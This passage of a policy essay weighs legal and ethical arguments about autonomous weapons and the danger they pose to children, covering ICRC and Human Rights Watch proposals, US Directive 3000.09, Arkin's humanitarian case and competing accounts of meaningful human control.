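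The second addition would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Many other things become lawful targets only temporarily, because of how the enemy uses them or where they are. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. Earlier versions of the draft contained this restriction, and the ICRC wants it restored.

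The two rules would have applied differently to the drone strike at Zaporizhzhia. The drone's software was apparently searching for propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered the attack. The second rule would have prohibited it, because a petrol station's propane tanks are not military by nature.

The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It puts many weapons that keep learning after activation in this group. Other autonomous weapons could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Where that is not feasible, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

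Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, proposes a ban on developing, producing and using two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. Every other autonomous weapon would have to remain under meaningful human control. The rules would bind police forces as well as armies. Stop Killer Robots shares the report's two aims of keeping meaningful human control over the use of force and preventing "digital dehumanization", the reduction of people to data.

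Amnesty's position is less specific. On 12 November 2026 it joined the other two groups in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026). The three groups asked governments to spend one year negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The statement does not list the weapons to be banned.

### The legal argument

The ICRC's legal argument runs as follows:

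1. Attackers may strike a person only while he or she is a lawful target.
2. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on status, conduct, intent and the likely effect of what the person is doing, and it can change within seconds.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge this at activation, without knowing who will trigger a strike, or where or when.
4. After activation the weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, and no profile can hold all the signs that a person is protected.
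5. So in any realistic battle, an autonomous weapon aimed at people carries a significant risk of killing someone whom the law protects.

The ICRC illustrates the importance of intent with the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he is stealing for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy. If the thief were a fifteen-year-old boy, a camera would record a slight figure carrying rifles away from a fence, whatever his motive.

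Surrender causes similar trouble because the law prescribes no single gesture for it. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands can look, in sensor data, much like one about to aim it. Wounded fighters may lie still, wave incoherently or stumble towards the enemy for help. A child abducted by an armed group a month ago may not know how to surrender.

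The law also forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that a swarm of anti-personnel weapons could violate this rule if the weapons cannot recognise wounds or surrender, because they would keep striking people who were already out of the fight.

Its August paper adds that such weapons would probably spread beyond the battlefield. Armed groups, criminals and police forces could acquire them. Police are allowed to use force only as a last resort, and an officer can try to talk a teenager into dropping a gun. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could do that effectively.

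The ICRC writes that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It does not claim that existing law already prohibits every such weapon, which is why it asks for a new rule.

### Would better sensors answer it?

A case for a ban that rests on machines misreading people should weaken as machines get better at reading them. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opposed fully autonomous weapons but conceded this point. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he expected machines to comply with the law in more and more situations, and he described a case in which a robot might do better than a person. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure he cannot identify, whereas a robot can move closer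 and fire only if someone fires at it. Provost wants soldiers to show similar caution when a possible target may be a child.

In a 2019 briefing note, *Targeting people*, the British weapons policy group Article 36 argued that legal categories such as direct participation in hostilities require value judgements in a particular context, and that sensor readings do not correspond to these categories. A better camera can detect a rifle with more certainty, but a person holding a rifle is not necessarily a lawful target. The note used the phrase "imaginary techno-fix" for the promise of a future machine that will recognise surrender.

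The ICRC replies that a sensor, however good, operates only after the user has decided to attack. It holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine.

Article 36's reply is strong where intent matters, as with the boy and the stolen rifles. It is weaker on recognising wounds and surrender, since a human soldier also has to go by what he can see. The ICRC's reply depends on a reading of the law that a government will not accept if it thinks a commander may rely on a well-tested machine much as he relies on trained soldiers. The legal argument therefore supports a ban as long as machines are bad at judging a person's intent or condition, but it cannot show that the ban should be permanent.

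An army could also reduce the risk by clearing everyone from an area before it activates the weapon. Article 36 objects that people found inside such a zone would be expected to show that they are not targets, even though the law puts the burden of identifying targets on the attacker. A child who went back for a lost goat would be in danger just for being there.

In 1996 states agreed on rules about fencing and monitoring minefields. A year later most of them decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC sees this as a precedent for treating weapons that target people more strictly than those that target objects.

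It also argues that bans work best before armies start using a weapon, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. There may not be much time left for such a ban. If the Ukrainian manufacturer's account of the test near Bakhmut is true, this has already begun to change.

### The argument from dignity

For Heyns, accuracy was only half of the matter. He asked whether machines could target people properly and then, supposing that they could, whether they should. His answer to the second question can be set out in five steps:

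1. A person whom soldiers may lawfully kill still has other rights, including the right to dignity.
2. Respecting a person's dignity means treating him or her as a separate, irreplaceable individual and never as a mere object.
3. A decision to kill meets this standard only if someone who understands what a life is has considered whether force is really necessary in the case at hand.
4. A machine has no such understanding, and the people who program and activate it are deciding in advance about hypothetical cases.
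5. So a fully autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if they are all lawful targets and it never makes a mistake.

Heyns compared a programmer who writes a target profile to a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory for a certain crime. Many lawyers consider mandatory death sentences a violation of the right to life, because the judge cannot weigh the particular case.

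He also thought people need hope. Someone facing a human enemy can hope for mercy, even if it rarely comes, but nobody can appeal to the humanity of a machine.

The ICRC relies on ethics as well as law. In an earlier position statement (ICRC, 2022), it said that using autonomous weapons against human beings "should be ruled out", partly to safeguard humanity. Human Rights Watch adds that this objection would remain even if engineers solved every problem of recognition. A profile based on weight, heat or sound would still reduce a person to a proxy. The weapon might correctly register a boy's height and the rifle he is carrying without understanding what it means to kill him.

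### Artillery and mines

If people have a right to individual consideration before anyone kills them, armies have been violating it for centuries, and much of ordinary warfare looks just as bad as the use of autonomous weapons. A gunner who shells a position many kilometres away may never see the people there, and the shell has no information about them. Someone who lays a mine may never see its victims either.

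Supporters of the dignity argument can accept that it also condemns anti-personnel mines. Most states have banned these mines, so condemning them is hardly absurd. However, states banned them because of their indiscriminate effects, so the ban shows only that the argument is not condemning a weapon most governments defend.

Heyns's argument does not rule out artillery, because he required human deliberation "somewhere in the decision-making loop", not over every shot. An officer who orders a barrage has considered a particular place at a particular time, and the shell does not then select another target.

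This keeps artillery acceptable, but it weakens the case for a complete ban. If an officer's deliberation before a barrage is enough, it may also be enough when he activates an autonomous weapon for ten minutes over a trench he knows is full of enemy soldiers. Heyns held a similar view. He thought that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control violate neither the right to life nor dignity, and that they might even enhance dignity by giving people more control over what they do.

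His argument therefore supports Human Rights Watch's first proposed ban, on weapons without meaningful human control, better than its second, on all autonomous weapons that target people. Anyone who defends the second ban on grounds of dignity has to believe that matching a person to a target profile is degrading in itself, however closely someone supervises it.

The dignity argument could also lead to more deaths. Suppose that soldiers clearing a town would kill five children by mistake and an autonomous weapon would kill two. Heyns acknowledged that better targeting might save many lives but still rejected full autonomy, because limits on force are not "simply a numbers game". He is right that numbers are not everything in the law of war, which forbids killing one prisoner to save two. But nobody in this example is choosing to kill a child, and it would be hard to tell the parents of the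 three additional children killed by the soldiers that a human mistake had respected their children's dignity.

### The soldier who does not shoot

A soldier might see an enemy fighter walking along a trench and realise that he is a boy of about thirteen. On Pack's strict reading of the law, the soldier may kill him. But the soldier might lower his weapon because the boy's rifle is almost as long as the boy. The boy would then survive because the soldier was free not to fire, even though no targeting rule protected him.

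That freedom is the subject of an argument by two Israeli law professors. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war better than people do. They object to them anyway:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to.
2. A soldier can therefore decide not to fire, up to the last moment, out of compassion or principle or even on a whim.
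3. This choice is part of human dignity. It lets the soldier remain more than a part in a machine, and it lets his enemy believe that his fate is still open. It also helps keep armies from attacking everything that the law allows them to attack.
4. Once an autonomous weapon is operating without meaningful human control, nobody can make this choice, and the weapon strikes whatever fits its instructions.
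5. So such a weapon conflicts with the humanitarian spirit of the law even if it never breaks a rule.

The two authors consider human control meaningful only if a person can intervene in the targeting decision during the attack itself. For them, choosing the area and time beforehand is not enough, whereas Heyns accepted control exercised earlier. They do not call for a separate ban on targeting people, but their argument would rule out any weapon that selects and kills people while nobody can stop it.

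One of their examples, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is a story in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man had become "visibly a fellow-creature", and Orwell did not feel like shooting him.

The argument is even stronger for a child fighter than for the man with the trousers. If Pack is right, a child's age can matter only to whether soldiers choose to shoot. An autonomous weapon set to attack anyone in that trench carrying a rifle would remove that choice, the child's last protection, and still comply fully with the law as Pack reads it.

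### Cruelty and programmed mercy

Soldiers can also use their discretion cruelly, for example against a boy they hate for killing their friends. Shany and Shereshevsky cite the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who insists that anyone counting soldiers' acts of compassion must also count the times they deliberately kill civilians. If Ukrainian civilians are right that drone pilots hunt them, those pilots are using the very discretion that the argument values to do so.

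Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they are defending choice itself, not claiming that soldiers are usually kind. This alone is not very persuasive, because a freedom that led to more dead children would not obviously be worth keeping. A better answer follows from their first premise. The law leaves soldiers free to spare a lawful target, but it makes deliberately killing a protected person a crime. An army could in principle preserve that freedom and prevent that crime by using software to block unlawful shots and having a person decide whether to take the lawful ones.

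They also concede that if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced harm and suffering, that could outweigh the value of choice, though they would set a high threshold. And they accept that engineers might one day build weapons that hold fire in some cases where the law permits an attack, which would weaken the argument.

The second concession matters a great deal for children. An army could program its weapons never to fire at anyone who appears to be under sixteen. If the weapons could recognise such children, the boy in the trench would be safer facing one of them than a soldier who might or might not take pity on him. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that few signs suggest states are planning anything like this, and that mercy written into software would still follow a script. The lack of evidence that states plan to build such weapons is a good reason not to count on them, but it would matter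 very little to the boy that the mercy was scripted.

An army might not want weapons designed to spare people, because mercy can endanger its own soldiers. A commander who remembers the British soldiers captured by the West Side Boys may well see a weapon that fires without hesitation as an improvement.

### The children inside the vehicle

Article 36 quotes an ICRC warning that weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft, as well as people nearby. A ban limited to weapons that target people would not address this danger.

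The ICRC's second proposal, which would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, would reduce the risk to children. It would be unlawful to use these weapons against buses, apartment buildings or ordinary pickup trucks that an armed group has taken over. But armoured personnel carriers would still be permissible targets, and one carrying recruited children may have the same outline, speed and engine heat as one carrying adults.

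The ICRC acknowledges that difficulties would remain even with a predictable weapon used only against objects, which is one reason it wants to confine such weapons to places without civilians. That limit would help a girl queuing for water near the carrier if the user could be sure she would not arrive after activation. It would do less for the recruited children inside the carrier, because some of them may be fighters, and a rule about the presence of civilians does not protect fighters. Neither of the two additions that the ICRC proposed in August includes this limit.

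Article 36 also foresaw a political risk. A 2019 German army position paper suggested that it would be enough to ban lethal autonomous weapons aimed primarily at people, excluding those meant mainly for use against objects. Article 36 called this view too narrow. Settling for such a ban would serve children poorly, because it would put no new limits on weapons aimed at vehicles and buildings.

The proposed bans also would not cover attacks in which people choose the targets, such as the Colombian air strikes that killed minors in 2025. Human Rights Watch's proposed general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force might cover some of these attacks, such as those based on a computer's list of targets, because it would apply to conduct and not only to a class of weapons. But a commander who knew there were children in a camp and decided to bomb it anyway would have had all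 the control the treaty would require.

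## The case that existing law and better machines are enough

Existing law forbids aiming any weapon at a child in a water queue, and governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons think rules of this kind already cover the subject. Some of them add that autonomous weapons might kill fewer children than soldiers do. A person can accept either argument without the other, for example by expecting autonomous weapons to kill fewer children but still wanting new rules for them.

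### Five governments and their reasons

At the CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but a few military powers prevented this. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. Türkiye also opposes a treaty, though the five governments have different reasons.

The United States maintains that existing law is adequate as long as each government applies it through its own policies, and that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which found little support, and brought another proposal to the November 2026 conference.

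Russia puts more weight on sovereignty. Its diplomats hold that the law needs no updating and that each state should decide how its forces keep control. In 2017 they complained that the Geneva talks had no working examples of such weapons to discuss. That complaint would be hard to defend now if a Russian drone did choose its own target in Zaporizhzhia.

Israel, like the United States, prefers "appropriate" human judgement to "meaningful human control", and it has argued that autonomy could help armies comply with the law. India objects mostly to the timing of a treaty, which it calls premature, and it worries about widening the technological gap between states. Unlike Russia's position, India's leaves room for a treaty later.

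Shortly before the experts adopted their draft elements in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war), according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Türkiye also did not read them as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It takes the word "must" in the draft to restate duties that states already have. It rejected the idea that the group's work was a step towards a treaty, or that it obliged anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye exports armed drones, so it has a commercial interest in not having to share them.

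Other states do not have to accept this reading, but the statement makes it harder to cite the draft's wording on control as a new duty that Türkiye has accepted.

The delegate also mentioned that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and India are not parties either. The protocol contains the written presumption that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian, the detailed list of precautions and a duty to review new weapons. Distinction and proportionality still bind these states as customary law, but the five governments do not all mean the same law when they call existing law sufficient.

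### Schmitt's legal argument

Michael Schmitt, an American law professor and former air force lawyer, made the best-known version of the legal argument in a 2013 article subtitled *A Reply to the Critics*. The article responded to an early call by Human Rights Watch for a ban.

Schmitt separates the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of an attack. A weapon is unlawful in itself only in a few cases, chiefly if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, if nobody can limit its effects, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. An autonomous weapon need not have any of these flaws. A commander could lawfully send one that cannot tell a soldier from a child against tanks in an empty desert. Existing law already forbids sending it into a market, so a treaty forbidding that would add nothing.

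So a new prohibition would either repeat the law or forbid attacks that endanger no civilians. Schmitt adds that a ban could work against the duty of precaution. An attacker may be obliged to use an autonomous weapon if using it is feasible and it would harm fewer civilians than anything else the attacker has.

This is a strong answer to the claim that no law governs autonomous weapons. The ICRC accepts much of it, but doubts that the commander can know enough when activating the weapon to apply the rules. Schmitt's desert is an easy case because the commander knows nobody is there. He lacks that knowledge about the places where recruited children and water queues are found.

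### What the American standard requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is better known as Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

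For designers, this means building a weapon that finishes its attacks within the time and area its user intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see what state it is in, and switch its functions on and off.

Testers must then try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. They must look for unexpected behaviour and test again after software changes. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive sets no figure for these and has no separate provision for children.

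Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets" and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this process in cases of urgent military need.

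Some weapons are exempt from senior review, such as supervised guns that defend a base or a ship against a sudden attack. But autonomous weapons are exempt only if they fire at materiel, such as incoming missiles. A new autonomous weapon designed to kill people must go through the full review unless the deputy secretary waives it. The United States, like the ICRC, distinguishes between people and objects as targets, but it requires a stricter review for weapons that target people, while the ICRC wants to ban them. The directive does not cover mines.

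### Why nobody has to approve each attack

If the Department of Defense required a person to approve every attack, no weapon that selects its own targets could pass the review.

American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement about the use of force in general, meaning how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon.

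Suppose a commander wants to use drones that attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain trench. He could meet the standard by studying the trench, limiting the attack to that trench and to ten minutes, and knowing from tests and training how the drones behave. If a thirteen-year-old with a rifle walks along the trench in the sixth minute, nobody has to look at him before a drone strikes, because the commander has already exercised his judgement about the trench.

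A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if a person chooses the individual target or a specific group of targets. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. A type of target is not a specific group, so a drone that searches for any propane tank would count as autonomous and would need approval.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter practice than the directive requires. One told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But the same article, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that under targeting doctrine revised in April, "completely autonomous systems" may be needed. Even if the official described current practice accurately, the directive does not require the Pentagon to maintain it.

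### The directive under pressure

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 to 24 pages, adding a flowchart and a new working group, but placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. That version was still in force in March 2026. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year.

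The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The latest version known to be public is still the one from January 2023.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. A week after it appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego (2026)). He asked whether the military's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

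The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The committee's June draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected targets. The committee was not moving towards a ban, since it also urged the Pentagon in the same draft to "maximize uses" of the technology.

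In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. The limit Anthropic wanted on weapons is not in the directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review.

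The June memorandum backs the Pentagon. It tells agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this order as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That goes a little beyond the wording, but the order will probably have that effect.

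### Could a ban cost children's lives?

The humanitarian case owes most to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who set it out in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Applied to children, it needs these premises:

1. Soldiers kill children whom they have no right to attack, because they are frightened, exhausted, angry or mistaken.
2. A machine has no life to protect, so it does not need to fire first in self-defence.
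3. Better sensors and more precise weapons can reduce harm to people who are not the target.
4. In some attacks, therefore, an autonomous weapon would kill fewer children than soldiers or older weapons would.
5. Armies would mostly use such weapons to replace more harmful attacks, not to carry out additional ones.

If all five are true, a ban on these weapons would cost some children their lives.

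The first premise is empirical and well supported. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Soldiers who were angriest or had seen the most combat were more likely to do so. The survey did not measure killings of children, but it is good evidence that stress makes soldiers treat civilians worse.

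The second premise is mainly about design. A soldier in the doorway of a dark room may shoot at the first movement, but an army can send in a robot and accept that whoever is inside may destroy it. In Geneva in 2018, the American government likewise listed a reduced need for immediate fire in self-defence among the benefits of autonomy. But the premise does not fit every machine. A small drone that attacks by exploding has a limited battery, so it cannot wait long to see whether someone is dangerous. A robot that escorts soldiers may have to fire early to protect them.

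The third premise is also empirical, and only partly supported. Guided bombs land closer to their aiming point than unguided ones. But precision reduces harm only if the attacker has chosen the right target, and an accurate drone that misidentifies a boy as a fighter will hit the boy. The White House memorandum states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" but offers no evidence. Engineers can test the separate question of whether sensors can recognise a child at all.

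Establishing the fourth premise would require comparing soldiers and autonomous weapons in similar attacks. Arkin offered only a prototype called the ethical governor, software that blocks a robot from firing unless the attack satisfies built-in rules, such as a ban on firing near a protected building. He demonstrated it in simulation, where the program was given reliable information about what was in front of it, whereas a battlefield robot would have to identify what was there itself.

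People who make the humanitarian argument tend to leave its fifth premise unstated, which is that the number of attacks will not rise enough to cancel out the lower death toll per attack. Suppose that 100 attacks by soldiers kill ten children, and that autonomous weapons kill half as many per attack. If the army then carries out 300 attacks because they have become cheaper and safer for its own side, 15 children die. The Pentagon's plans make this a practical concern. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command, due to begin operating by October 2027, has the mission of rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The total might still fall if an army used the extra weapons to replace artillery.

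Arkin's argument is also stronger against some bans than others. An autonomous gun that shoots down rockets heading for a town saves children, and the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not cover it. The argument is a serious objection to that ban only where the alternative is soldiers fighting at close range, as when they clear houses.

### Claims about future weapons

Critics reply that supporters of autonomy compare current soldiers with future machines. Arkin largely accepts this. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the weapons could meet international standards, and he has always described his goal as a matter for research. His argument therefore does not support fielding such weapons before a government has shown that they harm fewer civilians.

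A defender of autonomy can answer that nobody will ever obtain that proof if a treaty prohibits development, as both the ICRC and Human Rights Watch propose. This is the best humanitarian objection to their bans. It is much weaker against a ban on use that states could lift after successful tests, although armies would be reluctant to pay for weapons they might never be allowed to use.

### Reviews that outsiders cannot check

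Schmitt's argument relies on governments to catch unlawful weapons before soldiers receive them. But governments review their own weapons, and Additional Protocol I does not require them to publish the results. Outsiders seldom learn what the reviewers tested, or whether they asked how the weapon responds to children.

The United States is more open than most countries. The directive is public, and Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Another provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress when the Pentagon waives the review. These rules allow some outside scrutiny, but a family abroad whose child dies in a strike cannot read the test results.

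The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a rare view of the process in October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Not all ten projects were weapons, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, which has less force than a directive. Even so, the findings make it hard to assume that internal review works.

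Under the directive, the Pentagon's independent testing office evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Faster legal reviews are not always worse. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September order for lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be enough for a device that brings down drones, but it would be very little time to assess how a weapon that targets people would respond to a boy who carries water for an armed group.

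### How certain an attacker must be

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions do not specify how certain an attacker must be that no child is present. The 2023 revision of the US Law of War Manual instructs commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but it gives no percentage either.

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, a military lawyer, acknowledged that an autonomous weapon would need algorithms that measure doubt precisely and adjust to the situation. Even if engineers manage this, somebody still has to decide how much doubt is too much. Suppose an army lets its drones strike whenever the software is at least 98 per cent sure that no child is within range of the blast. Even if those estimates are accurate, 500 strikes made at exactly 98 per cent would include about ten with a child in range.

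Supporters of existing law can fairly respond that it doesn't give soldiers a percentage for how certain they must be about a target, and that a figure in a treaty would be arbitrary. But a software threshold applies to every drone that uses it, rather than only to the situation one soldier faces. Existing law lets each army set that threshold for itself and keep it secret.

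## The case for permitting them under required human control

Many governments want international rules to settle some questions that each army now decides for itself, without banning every autonomous weapon that targets people. Under what diplomats call the two-tier approach, they would prohibit weapons that nobody can control and regulate the rest. France and Spain both said in September 2026 that the elements the experts had just adopted follow this approach, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

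The ICRC also combines prohibitions with limits, but it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Without that prohibition, the two-tier approach lets an army use such a weapon if people control it well enough.

Supporters of required human control argue that autonomous weapons differ in the risk they pose to children. A gun that shoots down missiles over the sea and a drone that hunts for armed trucks in a town both select their own targets, but only the drone is likely to come across a child. Banning both would deprive ships of a defence, while adding no new rules would let each army decide how to use the drone. Its users can make it safer by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. Existing law sets out what harm users must avoid, but does not specifically address these limits. A treaty could do so, and engineers would then know what to build.

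The second tier permits nearly any autonomous weapon if "control" is defined loosely, but no weapon that selects its own targets if it is defined strictly enough.

### A drone over a village

Suppose an armed group has moved into a village. An officer launches a loitering drone that will circle for two hours, search for pickup trucks with mounted machine guns, and dive at the first one it recognises. Surveillance video from that morning showed two such trucks and an empty street. The village school lets out an hour after launch. The drone's software does not check for people, nobody has to approve the strike, and the officer cannot call the drone back.

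The answer to whether he has meaningful human control over this attack depends on which account of control one accepts.

### Article 36's elements

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. In a later paper, it explained that control must be "meaningful" because someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him is not really in control.

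The 2013 paper listed three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the area, why something counts as a target and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who made these decisions must be accountable for the result. By 2016 the group had added that the technology should be predictable and that someone should be able to intervene in time. Human Rights Watch (2016) similarly required human perception and judgement to inform the decision to use lethal force "in a specific instance".

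The first problem is the officer's information, which is a few hours old at launch and wrong once school is out. He took a positive action, but before anyone could know which truck the drone would hit or who would be standing beside it. Article 36 would want a shorter flight, fresher video and a way to stop the drone.

The account does not specify how short the flight must be. An army that wanted to keep its two-hour flight could claim that its information was adequate, and the three elements alone would not disprove this.

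### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a different test in 2018. They adapted it from theories of moral responsibility, which ask whether a person's conduct responds to reasons. In their view people have meaningful control over a system when it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
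- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for what it does.

Thirty schoolchildren walking past a truck are a strong reason not to destroy it. The officer's drone cannot respond to that reason because it searches only for trucks, so it fails the tracking condition however carefully he planned the flight. A video link would help only if the person watching noticed the children and acted. But a drone that reliably turned away whenever children came near might meet the condition even with nobody watching.

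The drone could also fail the tracing condition. If the manufacturer told the officer only that the software recognises armed trucks 95 per cent of the time, he may not realise that it takes no account of people. The engineers know this, but they may not know that he is sending the drone over a village.

An advantage of this account is that engineers can test for tracking by checking whether the drone turns away. But somebody must first decide which reasons matter. If a fourteen-year-old is manning the gun on the truck, Provost would count his age as a reason to look for a milder method, while Pack reads the law as giving his age no weight. The drone's designers would have to choose between these views.

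### Rules that vary with the weapon

The Italian law professor Daniele Amoroso and the Italian philosopher of technology Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2020 that no single level of control suits every weapon. They expect the human operator to catch the machine's mistakes, be accountable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions.

How much control is needed depends on what the weapon does, where and how. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose that states agree on rules that assign a level of control to each kind of mission. At the highest level, a person finds and chooses the target. At lower levels, a person approves the machine's choice or has a short time to veto it. At the lowest level, nobody is involved after activation. The strict levels would apply by default, and states would have to agree on exceptions, such as for guns that defend people against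 incoming missiles.

An attack on a populated village clearly falls outside any such exception. Someone would at least have to approve the strike on the truck, so the drone would need a working link to its operator and would have to hold its fire if jamming cut that link. The rule is clear, but many armies would resist it because they want autonomy partly so that drones can still attack when the enemy jams the link.

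The officer's plan is unacceptable under all three accounts, but the fixes differ. Article 36 would shorten the flight and update the information, the two Delft philosophers could accept better software, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a person watch a screen.

The approval rule and the tracking condition work better together than either does alone. For the schoolchildren, the approval rule looks like the safest default because it is meant to make someone look at the street just before the strike, but an operator who approved each target in two seconds without really looking would still formally comply. That operator would fail the tracking condition, which requires that the presence of children would actually have changed what happened.

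### Command instead of control

Another objection is that officers exercise command rather than control. A battalion commander gives several hundred soldiers a task, an area and rules, and she answers for the outcome, but she does not control their rifles the way a pilot controls an aircraft. On this view, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is also exercising command, and requiring him to control each strike would demand more than armies have ever demanded of a commander.

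*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposes the law on commanders' liability as a model for defining meaningful human control. It also cites Karl Chang, an American official who told the Geneva experts in 2019 that he was sceptical about determining what level of control the law requires.

The British delegate made a similar argument in the experts' last week of talks in 2026, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). She wanted the text to reflect how states control their armed forces as well as their weapons. She said human mechanisms of control are "only one facet" of the controls that the law may require.

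Command describes the village case well. The officer gave the drone a task, an area and a time limit, much as he would brief a patrol. But a patrol would notice that school had let out, and it could wait. Its members could refuse an order to fire at the truck with children around it, and a court could try them if they obeyed. A commander is liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and did nothing to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime or disobey an order. Calling the relationship "command" therefore explains why the officer is responsible, but it does not give the drone the judgement that a good commander relies on his soldiers to use.

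### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

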